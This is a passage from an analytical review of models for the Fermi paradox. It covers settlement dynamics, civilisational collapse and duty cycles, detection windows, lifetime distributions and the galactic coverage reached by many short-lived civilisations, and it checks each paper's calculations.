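In Gros's model, expanding civilisations found new ones at rate g and lose interest in expanding at rate c_E, while stagnant ones regain interest at rate c_S. The e terms are the rates at which civilisations go extinct, and the b terms are the rates at which new ones evolve. Gros shows that if losses exceed growth, the population can settle at a steady level, possibly well above one civilisation per galaxy.

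The equations give the exact condition for this:

g − e_E < c_E × e_S/(e_S + c_S)

The last fraction is the probability that a stagnant settlement dies out before it regains interest. Suppose an expanding settlement founds another every million years, loses interest after 500,000 years on average and never dies while it is expanding. The population then stays limited only if more than half of the settlements that lose interest die out without regaining it. If stagnant settlements never die, the fraction is zero and the expansion continues, however short each period of interest is. For the same reason, occasional changes of policy were enough to restart the stalled expansions in Wiley's percolation model.

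Gros does not estimate any of the rates. The model also assumes that new settlements don't reliably inherit an interest in expansion. Gros allows for exceptional civilisations that keep founding settlements for ever, but points out that they would add to the total only linearly. That is true if their offspring lose interest as readily as everyone else's. If one lineage passed on its commitment to expansion, its numbers would grow exponentially.

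### Compact civilisations

*Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) gives a reason why a loss of interest in expansion might be permanent. It contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads from star to star and uses ever more resources, with a "city-state", which stays in its home system, perhaps with a few neighbouring ones, and concentrates on using what it has more efficiently.

Ćirković expects advanced civilisations to become postbiological, with minds that run on machines. They would have no genes to pass on and no need to fill every habitat, so the biological motives for expansion would fade. A spread-out civilisation would also be less efficient, because a signal crosses a planetary system in hours but takes years to reach the next star. A compact civilisation might not have to leave even when its star died, because fusion releases less than 1% of a star's mass as useful energy, and the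 gravity of the remnant could supply at least ten times more.

*Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* is an earlier statement of the idea. It argues that colonial expansion has been the exception in human history, and that China and the Catholic Church lasted so long because they understood their limits. These are odd examples, since the Catholic Church has sent missionaries to every inhabited continent. Greek city-states also founded colonies from Spain to the Black Sea.

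The idea also has a more serious problem. Ćirković expects city-states to watch the Galaxy closely with interstellar probes, so some of them should have come here. We might have overlooked a small probe, but the city-state idea still explains the absence of settlers better than the absence of all visitors. Natural selection also doesn't require genes. If machine minds copy themselves and the copies differ in how much they want to spread, those that want it most will become more common.

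### Competition at the frontier

The economist Robin Hanson based a model of settlement on that kind of selection. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) assumes that nothing travels faster than light and examines which settlers would end up at the edge of an expansion. We don't need to know what most settlers want, because those at the edge are the ones who moved fastest.

Suppose two groups have ships that travel at 0.1c and make hops of ten light-years. One spends 400 years developing each new system before launching again, and the other spends 100. After 10,000 years, the patient group has advanced 200 light-years and the hasty one 500. The hasty group has already settled every system that the patient group might have reached next. Its settlements inherit its habits, and any that pause for only 50 years will overtake the rest.

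Hanson used this selection effect to work out which systems the winning settlers would choose, how long they would stay, how many ships they would launch and how far those ships would fly. These settlers gain nothing at the frontier by conserving a system or developing it fully. In his model, the expansion continues but leaves much of the space behind it empty and quiet, with vast unused resources and a few isolated habitable places like ours.

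Selection also works against that emptiness. Once the frontier has passed, a group willing to develop the unused resources slowly could move in without competing against faster rivals. The regions would stay empty only if the first settlers had used up whatever later ones would need, or had left nobody nearby to come back.

Ćirković objects to Hanson's evolutionary reasoning in general, arguing that expansion is only one of many paths open to a postbiological civilisation. But Hanson's argument needs only a few civilisations to expand. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) accepts that most might choose not to, but points out that those that do will end up with nearly all the universe's resources.

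### A simulation with collapse and conflict

*Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer, 2024) simulates collapse, settlement and war together, with 200 habitable planets scattered over a flat disc. On each inhabited planet, equations track population, technology and the state of the environment. Technology lets the planet support more people, but it also consumes the environment and causes deaths through pollution and fighting. If these get out of balance, the planet's civilisation collapses.

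A planet with enough people and technology sends an expedition to its nearest neighbour. If another civilisation lives there, the two sides fight according to Lanchester's equations, in which each side loses soldiers in proportion to the size and effectiveness of the other:

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

R and G are the numbers of red and green soldiers, and r and g are their effectiveness, which depends on technology. A side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, and the stronger side wins. In Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer's example, 3,000 red soldiers with an effectiveness of 0.1 face 2,000 green soldiers with an effectiveness of 0.3. Red's strength is 0.9 million and green's is 1.2 million, so green wins, with 1,000 soldiers left.

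When each planet could send only two, three or four expeditions, a single civilisation expanded, declined and then levelled off. It settled the whole disc only if the limit was at least three, and even then it later lost all but the most suitable planets, which left large gaps. Only civilisations with no limit on expeditions kept all their planets. When two civilisations started at about the same time, they ended up with roughly half the planets each. If one started earlier, it either wiped out the other or left it with a few planets.

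In the simulation, the dominant civilisation stops expanding because its planets have used up their expeditions, have no neighbours left to settle, or keep sending settlers to planets where they die. Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer see the surviving small civilisation as support for the zoo hypothesis, the idea that advanced civilisations know about us and choose to leave us alone, but no civilisation in the simulation makes such a choice.

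Expansion stops mainly because of the limit on expeditions. A planet that has reached the limit never launches again, even if a neighbouring system has long been empty. This resembles Landis's assumption that some settlements permanently refuse to expand, and occasional changes of policy would undermine both. The planets also stay still, so no new neighbours come within reach.

### Expansion that nobody notices

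Expansion might seem to have stopped when it is only hard to detect. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that once a civilisation has industry in space that AI can run and repair, it would be irrational not to send at least a few small probes to other stars as backups. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 0.01c has 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, about as much energy as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre in nine hours at Earth's distance from the Sun. At one launch a year, a civilisation could send a probe towards each of the 10,000 or so stars within 100 light-years in 10,000 years. Ivliev expects such an expansion to use little power and rarely transmit, so we would struggle to see it.

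The argument uses rough estimates and no simulation. The energy figure leaves out braking at the destination, and a probe would also have to work after a voyage of up to 10,000 years. Quiet expansion could explain why we see no great engineering works, but it makes the absence of probes here harder to explain. Ivliev accepts this and concludes that probably no old civilisation capable of such expansion ever arose within reach of us. The rarity of such civilisations would then explain Fact A, whether or not they would be quiet.

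### One cause for every settlement

A cause that stops most settlements from expanding may still not stop the expansion, because any of the others can continue it. Critics call it the monocultural fallacy to assume that a single culture and policy prevail across a civilisation spread over many stars, or across all civilisations in the Galaxy. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) has a similar rule, the non-exclusivity requirement, and criticises explanations that assume settlement follows the same pattern everywhere. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations and the cosmological expansion* (2015) applies the point to a civilisation that occupies a whole galaxy and has self-replicating ships that take few resources to build. A mild preference for going further in any one of its 100 billion systems would be enough to continue the expansion.

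The strength of this objection to causes that act before the first starship depends on how many civilisations there have been. Suppose each has a 99% chance of collapsing or losing interest before it leaves home. The chance that all of them stopped is about one in 23,000 if there have been 1,000 independent civilisations, but about 90% if there have been ten. A cause with exceptions is therefore a good explanation if civilisations are rare, but a poor one if they are common.

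The objection becomes stronger after the first few settlements, provided that settlements fail independently. McInnes, and later Haqq-Misra and Baum, suggested that they might not, because pressure on one world could spread to the next. Wiley replies that the distances are too great. Settlements could harm each other by sending people, taking resources or transmitting ideas. Taking resources makes little sense, because people weigh far less than what they consume and so are easier to move.

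Wiley estimated the flow of people by assuming a ship the size of Daedalus, a 1970s design for a fusion-powered probe, with room for 200 passengers. Collecting its helium fuel from Jupiter's atmosphere would take 20 years. If the home system sends one ship every 20 years and has four settled neighbours, each receives an average of 50 people in that time, too few to have a noticeable effect on a world of billions. A failing settlement might also lose the ability to build ships, as the Easter Islanders did, in Wiley's account, when they cut down the trees they needed for ocean-going canoes. Their collapse didn't spread to other islands.

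Wiley concludes that a civilisation becomes more likely to survive as it spreads. If each settlement has a 90% chance of dying before it founds another, the chance that all of them fail this way is 35% for ten settlements and 0.5% for fifty. But these figures cover only one generation. If each successful settlement founds just one other, fifty settlements become five on average, and the line soon dies out.

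The estimate of 50 people is also very rough, as Wiley admits. Faster shipbuilding or storing passengers as software would raise it. Fifty newcomers could be a real burden on a settlement of a few hundred. Wiley leaves out destructive ideas because they are not a resource problem. However, a radio message can carry one to every settlement within range. Deliberate attacks could also spread between stars, and limiting migration would do little to prevent them.

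Settlements could also fail in the same way without any contact, because they all inherited the same weakness, such as a tendency towards burnout. Wong and Bartlett estimate that if humanity collapsed today, it would have lasted 1,000 to 10,000 years since the first cities or writing. Suppose every settlement lasts 5,000 years from its founding. With the slow ships of the earlier examples and a range of ten light-years, the launch time is about 1,340 years if every system is settleable, and the expansion continues despite the constant collapses. If only one system in ten is settleable, the launch time is about 53,000 years, and the expansion dies out except perhaps in a few local clusters.

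## How long a civilisation stays detectable

A collapsed civilisation can also recover on its own planet, without settlers from elsewhere. It then alternates between active and dormant periods, and astronomers on another world might look during either. Its duty cycle is the share of time it is active. Blanco and colleagues, who simulated ten possible futures of Earth, suggest that low duty cycles could help explain the Great Silence.

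### A model of collapse and recovery

The simulation follows two quantities from year to year: a stock of resources, R, and a level of technology, T, which starts at 1. In an active year,

T (next year) = T + r

R (next year) = R − δ

so technology rises by a fixed amount r and the civilisation uses up δ units of its resources. It collapses if the stock runs out. It also collapses if a disaster strikes, which has the same probability h every year, however much of the stock is left. After either kind of collapse, the stock is zero and only part of the technology survives. The civilisation lies dormant for some decades and then restarts with a fraction of its original stock. Blanco and colleagues count it as active, and so as detectable, whenever it has any resources at all.

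The ten futures come from a 2025 study by Haqq-Misra and others, which described each in words. They include "Big Brother is Watching", an authoritarian state short of resources, and "Golden Age", an egalitarian society with plentiful resources. Blanco and colleagues took the growth rates of technology from that study and chose the other values to fit each description. For example, they expected a single ruler to organise rebuilding quickly, so they set dormancy at about 40 to 60 years for such societies, compared with 50 to 100 years under a small elite. They acknowledge that these values do not come from observation. They ran each scenario 200 times over 1,000 years, varying the stock and the rate of use by about 5% and the dormancy by about ten years.

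In the scenario "Ouroboros", a civilisation repeatedly collapses and regrows. The scenario has no random disasters, so we can calculate its duty cycle, the fraction of time the civilisation is active, by hand. The civilisation starts with a stock of 800 units and uses 1.3 a year, so the stock lasts 615 years. It then lies dormant for 70 years and restarts in year 685 with 35% of the original stock, or 280 units, which last 215 years, until year 901. After another 70 dormant years, it restarts in year 971 and is active for the last 29 years of the simulation. In total, it is active for 860 of the 1,000 years, a duty cycle of 0.86. The simulated runs averaged 0.87.

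The first active period is much longer than the others because only then does the civilisation have its full stock. Every later cycle has 215 active years and 70 dormant ones, which is a duty cycle of 0.75. The same calculation for other scenarios shows how much the 1,000-year limit matters:

| Scenario | Starting stock | Use per year | Dormant years | Stock at restart | Duty cycle over 1,000 years | Duty cycle in later cycles |
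|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | 600 | 2.5 | 100 | 10% | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Restoration | 400 | 1.5 | 60 | 20% | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Ouroboros | 800 | 1.3 | 70 | 35% | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Deus Ex Machina | 900 | 1.3 | 70 | 35% | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Transhumanism | 2,500 | 0.1 | 20 | 80% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Golden Age | 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Golden Age and a similar scenario, "Out of Eden", did not collapse in any run. Blanco and colleagues had made collapse impossible by setting both scenarios' resource use and risk of disaster to zero.

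### What the duty cycle depends on

In seven of the ten scenarios, the civilisation collapsed in every run. For these seven, Blanco and colleagues varied one input at a time: the stock at restart (10% to 80%), the yearly use (0.1 to 2.5 units), the dormancy (5 to 100 years) and the yearly risk of disaster (zero to 0.5%). The stock at restart and the yearly use usually made the most difference. The exception was "Sword of Damocles", a high-technology society with a 0.5% yearly risk of disaster, where that risk mattered most. Blanco and colleagues conclude that using fewer resources may do at least as much to prevent collapse as guarding against disasters, and they recommend seed vaults and stores of practical knowledge to leave survivors with more to restart from.

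Small changes sometimes had large effects, which the paper interprets as a sign that well-chosen investments could bring disproportionate benefits. But some of these jumps come from the length of the simulation. In Living with the Land, the stock lasts 240 years at 2.5 units a year and 1,000 years at 0.6. At any rate below 0.6, the first collapse would come after the simulation ends, so the duty cycle is 1. The model doesn't replenish resources while the civilisation is using them, so slower use only postpones the collapse.

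In the model, the level of technology has no effect on the duty cycle because it doesn't influence how fast a civilisation uses resources, how often disasters strike or how well it recovers. The model therefore probably overstates how detectable some civilisations would be. The civilisation in Living with the Land loses 80% of its technology in each collapse. After the third collapse, it never regains even a fifth of its starting level, but the model still counts it as detectable whenever it is active. If detection required at least half the starting level, the civilisation would be detectable for about 26% of the 1,000 years instead of 38%.

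### Does intermittent activity explain the silence?

Blanco and colleagues propose replacing L in the Drake equation, in its sense of the detectable phase, with an effective value:

L_eff = duty cycle × total span

They argue that a galaxy full of civilisations with low duty cycles would be mostly silent. The formula is reasonable, but the effect is small. A duty cycle of 0.38 cuts the number of civilisations detectable at any moment by a factor of 2.6, and a duty cycle of 0.19 cuts it by a factor of about five. If ten civilisations are close enough for us to detect and each is active 38% of the time, the chance that all ten are dormant at once is less than 1%. With 1,000 civilisations in range, we would have an even chance of silence only if each were active for about seven years in every 10,000.

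They also point out that two intermittent civilisations can see each other only when both are active. If each has a duty cycle of 0.38, meaning it is active 38% of the time, both are active 14% of the time. But we know ours is active now, so only the other civilisation's duty cycle affects what we should expect to see.

A civilisation's total span matters more than the fraction of it spent active. A civilisation active for 19% of a million years would have 190,000 active years, far more than one that lasted 10,000 years without a break. The simulation does not estimate total span because every run stops after 1,000 years. Recovery makes civilisations easier to find by adding active years. Ouroboros was active for 860 years, but would have been active for only 615 if it had ended at its first collapse.

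We can compare these factors with an estimate that starts from the silence. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, assume a million Earth-like habitable planets, each of which can support life for about five billion years and produces one technological civilisation in that time. The expected number at any moment is then

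N = 1,000,000 × L / 5,000,000,000

which reaches one when L is 5,000 years. Rahvar and Rouhani count us as that one, and conclude that civilisations last no longer than this on average if they are as common as assumed. With a duty cycle of 0.38, the limit on the total span would rise to about 13,000 years. But they consider anything from 100,000 to ten million habitable planets plausible, which moves the limit between 50,000 and 500 years. If only one planet in a thousand produced a civilisation, it would be five million years. Intermittent activity makes little difference next to uncertainties of this size.

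The limit also assumes that we would have noticed any other civilisation. We see each star at only one moment in its past, so we would miss a civilisation that was silent at that moment. The light now reaching us is therefore not the complete census of the Galaxy's last 100,000 years that Rahvar and Rouhani describe.

### Active but undetectable

An active civilisation might also be undetectable because its technology has changed. *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett, 2026) gives the example of Earth. Between about 1930 and 1990, our strongest radio signals came from a few powerful analogue transmitters. Since then we have increasingly used large numbers of weak digital devices, whose signals spread over many frequencies. Most radio searches still look for narrowband signals of the older kind.

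Garrett assumes that a civilisation's level of technology doubles at regular intervals. Below some level K_min its signals are too faint for us to detect, and above K_max it uses methods we don't know how to look for. The time between the two is

detection window = doubling time × log₂(K_max/K_min).

Garrett takes the upper level to be a million times the lower one, which is about 20 doublings. If technology doubles every 100 years, as Garrett estimates for pre-industrial societies, a civilisation stays detectable for 2,000 years. That falls to 500 years if the doubling time is 25 years, and to 100 years if it is five, which Garrett thinks likely in the early period of artificial intelligence. With still faster growth it could be under 20 years. Searches would tend to find civilisations that develop slowly, because they stay detectable longest.

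If a civilisation lasts 100,000 years but is detectable for only 100 of them, the number we could detect would fall by a factor of 1,000, so a short window could explain much more of the silence than dormancy does. But this explanation requires technology to keep doubling until it leaves our range, and to leave behind nothing we could recognise. Garrett acknowledges that physical limits or a deliberate choice could stop the growth, and that some civilisations might keep powerful beacons running. Any civilisation that uses a great deal of energy must also give off heat, whatever its technology, so Garrett recommends searching for that too.

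### A constant risk every year

As with settlements, the average lifetime of civilisations can hide large differences between them. The simplest assumption is that a civilisation has the same chance of ending in every year of its existence. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, derives such a risk from two numbers. E is how many people or groups could end civilisation, and P is the chance each year that any particular one of them does. The probability that civilisation survives for y years is

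C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

which gives a median lifetime of about 0.7/(EP) and an average of about 1/(EP).

Sotos puts E, the number of people able to end a civilisation, at two in the nuclear age (the leaders of the United States and Russia), but expects biotechnology to raise it. Almost 180,000 people published at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If a million people could make a civilisation-ending organism, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of releasing it, the median lifetime of a civilisation would be 700 years. The number of survivors would halve every 700 years, so after 80 halvings, or 56,000 years, only about one in 10²⁴ would be left. As the visible universe has roughly 10²⁴ stars, Sotos considers this enough to explain why we see no other civilisations.

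Even this model predicts that the first civilisation we find will be longer-lived than average, because a civilisation that lasts twice as long has twice the chance of being active when we look. Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020), in *Contact Inequality*, compare this to visiting an old forest, where trees that live for 1,000 years might be 1% of all the trees that ever grow there but 10% of those standing on a given day. If p(L) is the distribution of lifetimes L for all civilisations, the distribution for detected ones is proportional to L × p(L).

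With a constant risk, this weighting doubles the average lifetime. In Sotos's example, all civilisations last 1,000 years on average, but those we could detect last 2,000. On average, we would find one halfway through its life, at an age of 1,000 years, and there is a 90% chance it would have been detectable for longer than the century we have used radio.

Kipping and colleagues accept that the result would reverse if longer-lived civilisations were harder to detect overall, perhaps because they hid. Garrett's detection windows would also weaken the result. If every civilisation were detectable for only 100 years, however long it lasted, longer-lived civilisations would be no more likely to be detected.

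### Unequal risks and Lindy's law

The figure of one in 10²⁴ depends on every civilisation facing the same risk. Sotos notes that if some individuals within a civilisation are more dangerous than others, it will tend to end sooner than the average would suggest. Differences between civilisations have the opposite effect, because the safest ones last far longer than the rest. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, works out what happens if the yearly risk is constant for each case but could lie anywhere between zero and some maximum K, with all values equally likely. The share that survives for t years is then

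S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

which is close to 1/(Kt) once t is large. To keep the average risk in Sotos's example at one in 1,000 per year, K has to be one in 500. After 56,000 years, about one civilisation in 112 would still exist, instead of one in 10²⁴.

Ord points out that this slow decline lasts only if some risks are arbitrarily close to zero. If no civilisation could get its yearly risk below one in 10,000, the share left after 56,000 years would fall to about one in 29,000, and later it would shrink exponentially. Even with that minimum risk, a modest spread of risks removes most of the 24 powers of ten. We don't know how much the risks vary, but it would be surprising if they were the same everywhere.

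When survival falls as 1/t, a civilisation of any age has an even chance of lasting as long again. This is a version of Lindy's law, the observation that for many things, such as books in print, a long past is a sign of a long future. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, apply the law to technosignatures, or observable signs of technology. They are concerned with those that need a continuous supply of energy, such as radio transmissions. They expect long-lasting signals to be rarer than short ones because they cost more to maintain, and assume a power law:

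p(L) ∝ L^(−α)

Here L is the duration of a signal, not of a civilisation. A larger α makes long signals rarer. If the average remaining duration is always a times a signal's present age, then α = 2 + 1/a. So α is 3 when the average remaining duration equals the present age, and 2 when the median does, as in the example of unequal risks.

Balbi and Grimaldi let signals last between one year and a billion years. They weight them by duration, as Kipping and colleagues did, and their formulas give very different first detections for different values of α:

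| α | 95% of all signals last less than | Half of detected signals last less than | 95% of detected signals last less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 million years | 500 million years | 950 million years |
| 2 | 20 years | 32,000 years | 350 million years |
| 2.5 | 7 years | 4 years | 400 years |
| 3 | 4.5 years | 2 years | 20 years |

The contrast is greatest when α is 2. Only one signal in 20 then lasts more than 20 years, but more than half of the signals we could detect last over 10,000 years, because the few long ones last so much longer than the rest. When α is 3, long signals are so rare that, even with this advantage, the first signal we detect would probably be brief. Blanco and colleagues cite this work as predicting that a detected signal would last under 100 years whenever α is 2 or more, but the formula gives that result only if α is at least about 2.65.

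The predicted durations also depend on the assumed minimum signal duration. For α = 3, the 20 years in the table is 20 times the minimum of one year. If the minimum were 100 years, the prediction would be 2,000 years.

If most signals were brief, there would also have to be a great many of them for us to detect one. Balbi and Grimaldi calculate that if α is above 2, some ten billion signals must have started over the Galaxy's history, or one every year, for us to expect one that is detectable now. They note that the Galaxy forms stars at least that fast, but the rate would still be remarkable unless each civilisation produced many separate signals. If α is 1 or less, a few signals over the Galaxy's history would be enough. Detecting a signal would therefore be some evidence that α is low and that the signal is long-lived. The table leaves out this evidence because it treats α as known.

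### Traces that outlast their makers

Some technosignatures need no upkeep and can remain after a civilisation has collapsed. Blanco and colleagues extend their model to cover these. If a trace lasts T_i years after its makers stop producing it, and the whole period is T_span, the probability that someone who looks at a random time could observe it is

p = duty cycle + min(T_i/T_span, 1 − duty cycle).

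The second term adds the time the trace persists, up to the full dormant time. Nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from burning fuel, disappears within days, so p is almost equal to the duty cycle. CFC-12, once a common refrigerant, lasts about 140 years in the atmosphere. If a civilisation with a duty cycle of 0.38 produced it, p over 1,000 years would be 0.38 + 140/1,000 = 0.52.

This estimate is too low for civilisations that collapse repeatedly, because the formula counts the 140 years only once. The civilisation in Living with the Land collapses about seven times in 1,000 years and lies dormant for 100 years each time. CFC-12 could persist through each gap, with about half of the gas still in the air when the civilisation restarts. If the civilisation made enough CFC-12 in each active period for a telescope to detect even half of it, the gas would be visible all the time. CFC-11, which lasts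 55 years, would be visible about 73% of the time, compared with 44% by the formula.

Other traces last much longer. Carbon tetrafluoride, another industrial gas, remains in the atmosphere for about 50,000 years. Satellites in low orbits fall within decades, but a belt of satellites far enough out to stay above one point on the planet could take tens of thousands of years to disperse. A civilisation that produced detectable amounts of carbon tetrafluoride for 200 years would leave a trace that lasted about 250 times as long. That lengthens the detectable period far more than a duty cycle of 0.38 shortens it. Blanco and colleagues accept that if many civilisations leave such traces, their fragility alone can't easily explain the silence.

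Balbi and Ćirković go further and treat the duration of a technosignature as almost entirely separate from the lifetime of its makers. They divide technosignatures into three types by how long they last: about a thousand years (Type A), a million years (Type B) or a billion years (Type C). If traces have appeared at a steady rate over the Galaxy's ten billion years, the number that must have appeared within 1,000 light-years of Earth for us to expect one today is:

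| Type | Typical duration | Number needed within 1,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 years | 10 million |
| B | 1 million years | 10,000 |
| C | 1 billion years | 10 |

About ten million star systems lie within that distance, so we could expect to find a Type A trace only if nearly every system had produced one. Ten Type C traces would be enough for us to expect to find one, even if the civilisations that made them had each lasted only a few thousand years.

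Balbi and Ćirković also simulated a million traces with random starting times, giving each tenfold range of durations the same probability, up to a billion years. Nearly all the traces detectable from Earth had lasted more than a million years, and their median age was over 100 million years. Since light crosses the Galaxy in 100,000 years, a trace that appeared 100 million years ago can be visible now only if it lasted at least 99.9 million years. Balbi and Ćirković conclude that any trace we find is probably very old, whatever the underlying distribution, but they tested only distributions in which long durations were common. Balbi's later work with Grimaldi showed that the conclusion fails when long durations are rare enough.

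They also tried a more realistic history, in which the risk of ending rises over the first 1,000 years, stays constant until 10,000 years and then falls, perhaps because the civilisation has learned to make artefacts that last. The median duration was only about 800 years, but roughly 1% of traces lasted more than a million years. About 30,000 traces within 1,000 light-years, or one for every 300 or so star systems, would then be enough for us to expect one now.

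These numbers concern only whether light from a trace could be reaching us. Balbi and Ćirković deliberately leave out how bright the trace is. Their examples of possible Type B or C traces include the Voyager probes, which no telescope could see from another star. Lasting a long time makes a trace easier to detect only if it is also large or bright enough to notice, and it seems likely that few long-lasting traces are.

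### A short, loud phase

Brightness might matter more for detection than duration. About a third of the stars visible to the naked eye are giants, although fewer than one star in a hundred is a giant, because we can see giants from much farther away. In *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, Kipping (2025) argues that the first civilisation we detect may be similarly unusual, in a brief and exceptionally bright phase that is possibly its last. He notes that a global nuclear war would be the brightest event humanity could produce today.

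The argument rests on a simple model. A source 10,000 times as bright is visible from 100 times as far, because brightness falls with the square of distance. The volume within that range is a million times as large. So if η is the fraction of their combined existence that civilisations spend in a loud phase,

loud detections / quiet detections ≈ η × (loud brightness / quiet brightness)^(3/2).

If civilisations are loud for a millionth of the time, the loud phase has to be 10,000 times as bright as the rest of their lifetime to account for half of all detections. A civilisation that lasts 10,000 years would be loud for about four days and would have to release 1% of its lifetime energy in that time.

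The exponent of 3/2 is right only where civilisations are spread evenly in all directions. The Galaxy is a thin disc, which makes a large difference for signals detectable from far away. Suppose we can detect quiet civilisations from 1,000 light-years away and loud ones from 100,000, which covers the whole Galaxy. The Galaxy has only about 10,000 times as many stars as the smaller region, rather than the million times as many that the exponent implies. At any given moment, we could then detect 100 quiet civilisations for every loud one.

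However, the formula counts only the loud phases visible at a single moment. A survey that watched the whole sky for ten years would catch about 1,000 times as many four-day loud phases as are visible at any one moment, while the quiet civilisations would mostly stay the same. Loud detections would then outnumber quiet ones by ten to one, even in a disc. This supports Kipping's advice to watch large areas of sky continuously for brief events that known astronomy can't explain.

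A four-day flash might be easier to detect than to identify. Unlike a beacon or a long-lived gas, it would be over by the time other telescopes looked, so astronomers would have to rule out every natural explanation using only what they had recorded at the time.

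## How much of the Galaxy many short-lived civilisations would reach

Even if no civilisation lasts long enough to settle the whole Galaxy, many of them together might reach most of it. Prantzos calculated how many this would take by combining the Drake equation with the speed of the settlement front.

### Spheres of influence

In the model, civilisations arise at random times and places. Each spreads in all directions at a constant front speed v until, after a lifetime L, it and all its settlements end together. Its sphere of influence is the volume it has reached at a given age. Prantzos treats the Galaxy as a disc with a radius R of 40,000 light-years and a thickness h of 3,260 light-years.

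The civilisations that exist at any moment have all ages from zero to L, so most have not reached their full size. For spheres that fit inside the disc, the average volume is

(1/L) ∫₀ᴸ (4π/3)(vt)³ dt = (π/3)(vL)³,

which is a quarter of the final volume. A larger sphere reaches the top and bottom of the disc and can then grow only sideways, as a cylinder of volume πh(vt)². The average is then (π/3)h(vL)², a third of the final volume. Multiplying by the number of civilisations N and dividing by the volume of the disc gives the covered fraction F:

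F = N(vL)³ / (3hR²) if vL is less than h

F = N(vL)² / (3R²) if vL is greater than h

N is the birth rate multiplied by L, so at a given birth rate F rises as the fourth power of L for small spheres and as the third power for large ones. Doubling the birth rate doubles the coverage, but doubling the lifetime multiplies it by 16 for small spheres and by 8 for large ones. The fractions of planets that develop life, intelligence and technology affect only the birth rate, so coverage rises in proportion to each of them.

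### Forty-eight civilisations

Suppose the front moves at 0.001c and each civilisation lasts ten million years. In *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, an earlier version of the model, the target systems are about 31 light-years apart and ships travel at 0.15c. The front would take about 31,000 years to cover that distance, but a voyage takes only about 200, so settlers could wait almost 31,000 years before the next launch and still maintain the front's speed.

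In ten million years the front advances 10,000 light-years, which is more than the thickness of the disc. The second formula then gives

F = N × 10,000² / (3 × 40,000²) = N/48,

so 48 civilisations are nominally enough to cover the Galaxy. The 2013 version would need only 16, because it gives every civilisation its final radius instead of averaging over ages.

For 48 civilisations to exist at once, one has to arise about every 208,000 years. If one new habitable planet forms every ten years, as Prantzos estimates, only about one planet in 21,000 would have to produce a civilisation. If civilisations arose just as often but lasted one million years, a tenth as long, there would be about five at a time, each reaching at most 1,000 light-years. F would then be 0.03%, lower by a factor of about 3,300.

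The table gives the lifetime needed for F = 1 at the same front speed, if civilisations arise on different shares of habitable planets.

| Share of habitable planets that produce a civilisation | Lifetime needed | Civilisations at any one time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 630,000 years | 63,000 |
| One in 100 | 2 million years | 2,000 |
| One in 10,000 | 8 million years | 78 |
| One in a million | 36 million years | 4 |

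If civilisations were a million times rarer, they would need to last only about 58 times as long. The last figure is somewhat too low, because the formula also counts the parts of a sphere beyond the edge of the disc. These parts make up a large share of the total when each civilisation nearly spans the Galaxy, but only about 8% in the example with 48.

Prantzos concludes that at realistic front speeds, below 0.01c, civilisations need to last more than about a million years to cover the Galaxy, however many there are. The formula supports this only if civilisations are fairly rare. At 0.01c, they need to last 780,000 years if one habitable planet in a thousand produces a civilisation, but only 110,000 years if every one does. Prantzos notes that mammal species last about a million years and invertebrate species about 11 million, but doubts whether this tells us much about technological species.

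### The chance that someone has reached us

Prantzos treats F as the probability that Earth is inside at least one sphere. This works when F is small, but some spheres overlap, and F counts the shared volume more than once. If civilisations arise independently, the number of spheres that contain a given place follows a Poisson distribution with an average of F. The probability that there are none is e^(−F), so the chance of being inside at least one is

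1 − e^(−F).

Under the formula, 48 civilisations would together reach 63% of the Galaxy, and 144 would reach 95%. The chance that they would reach us would be lower. The formula assumes civilisations are spread evenly, but in Prantzos's simulations they are more common towards the centre of the Galaxy, where there are more stars. At the Sun's distance from the centre they would be about 60% as common as on average, which would lower our chance with 48 civilisations from 63% to a little under half.

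But F counts only civilisations that exist now, and an extinct one could have left traces here. In the example, each civilisation eventually covers a sixteenth of the Galaxy, so a new one reaches Earth about every 3.3 million years. If we could recognise traces up to ten million years old, an average of four civilisations would have been here during that time, and the chance that none had been here would be less than 2%. In such a galaxy, it would be unremarkable to find no settlers here now, but hard to explain why we found no traces of any, unless they had little effect on the Solar System.

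The model assumes that every civilisation expands. If only one in ten does, F falls from 1 to 0.1 and the chance that we are inside a sphere falls from 63% to about 10%. A general reluctance to expand is therefore a better explanation for why no civilisation has reached us if civilisations are short-lived than if they last indefinitely. A single exception that lasts ten million years reaches at most a sixteenth of the Galaxy, while one that lasts indefinitely could settle all of it.

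Prantzos makes a related distinction between a weak and a strong Fermi paradox. The paradox is weak if there are fewer than about 100 civilisations, since each might have its own reason for not coming. It is also weak if a front would have to move faster than 0.01c to reach us. *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* acknowledges that the figure of 100 is arbitrary.

Prantzos leaves open what happens when two civilisations meet. Jeremiah Ostriker and Edwin Turner argued in 1986 that competition would slow expansion and leave some regions empty for long periods. But if civilisations stopped at each other's borders, they would still cover most of the same volume, because each place would belong to whoever arrived first. The main difference would come when a civilisation ended, because its neighbours would need time to move into its space.

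A civilisation is also unlikely to end everywhere at once, because after ten million years its settlements would be up to 20,000 light-years apart.

### If settlers spread by diffusion

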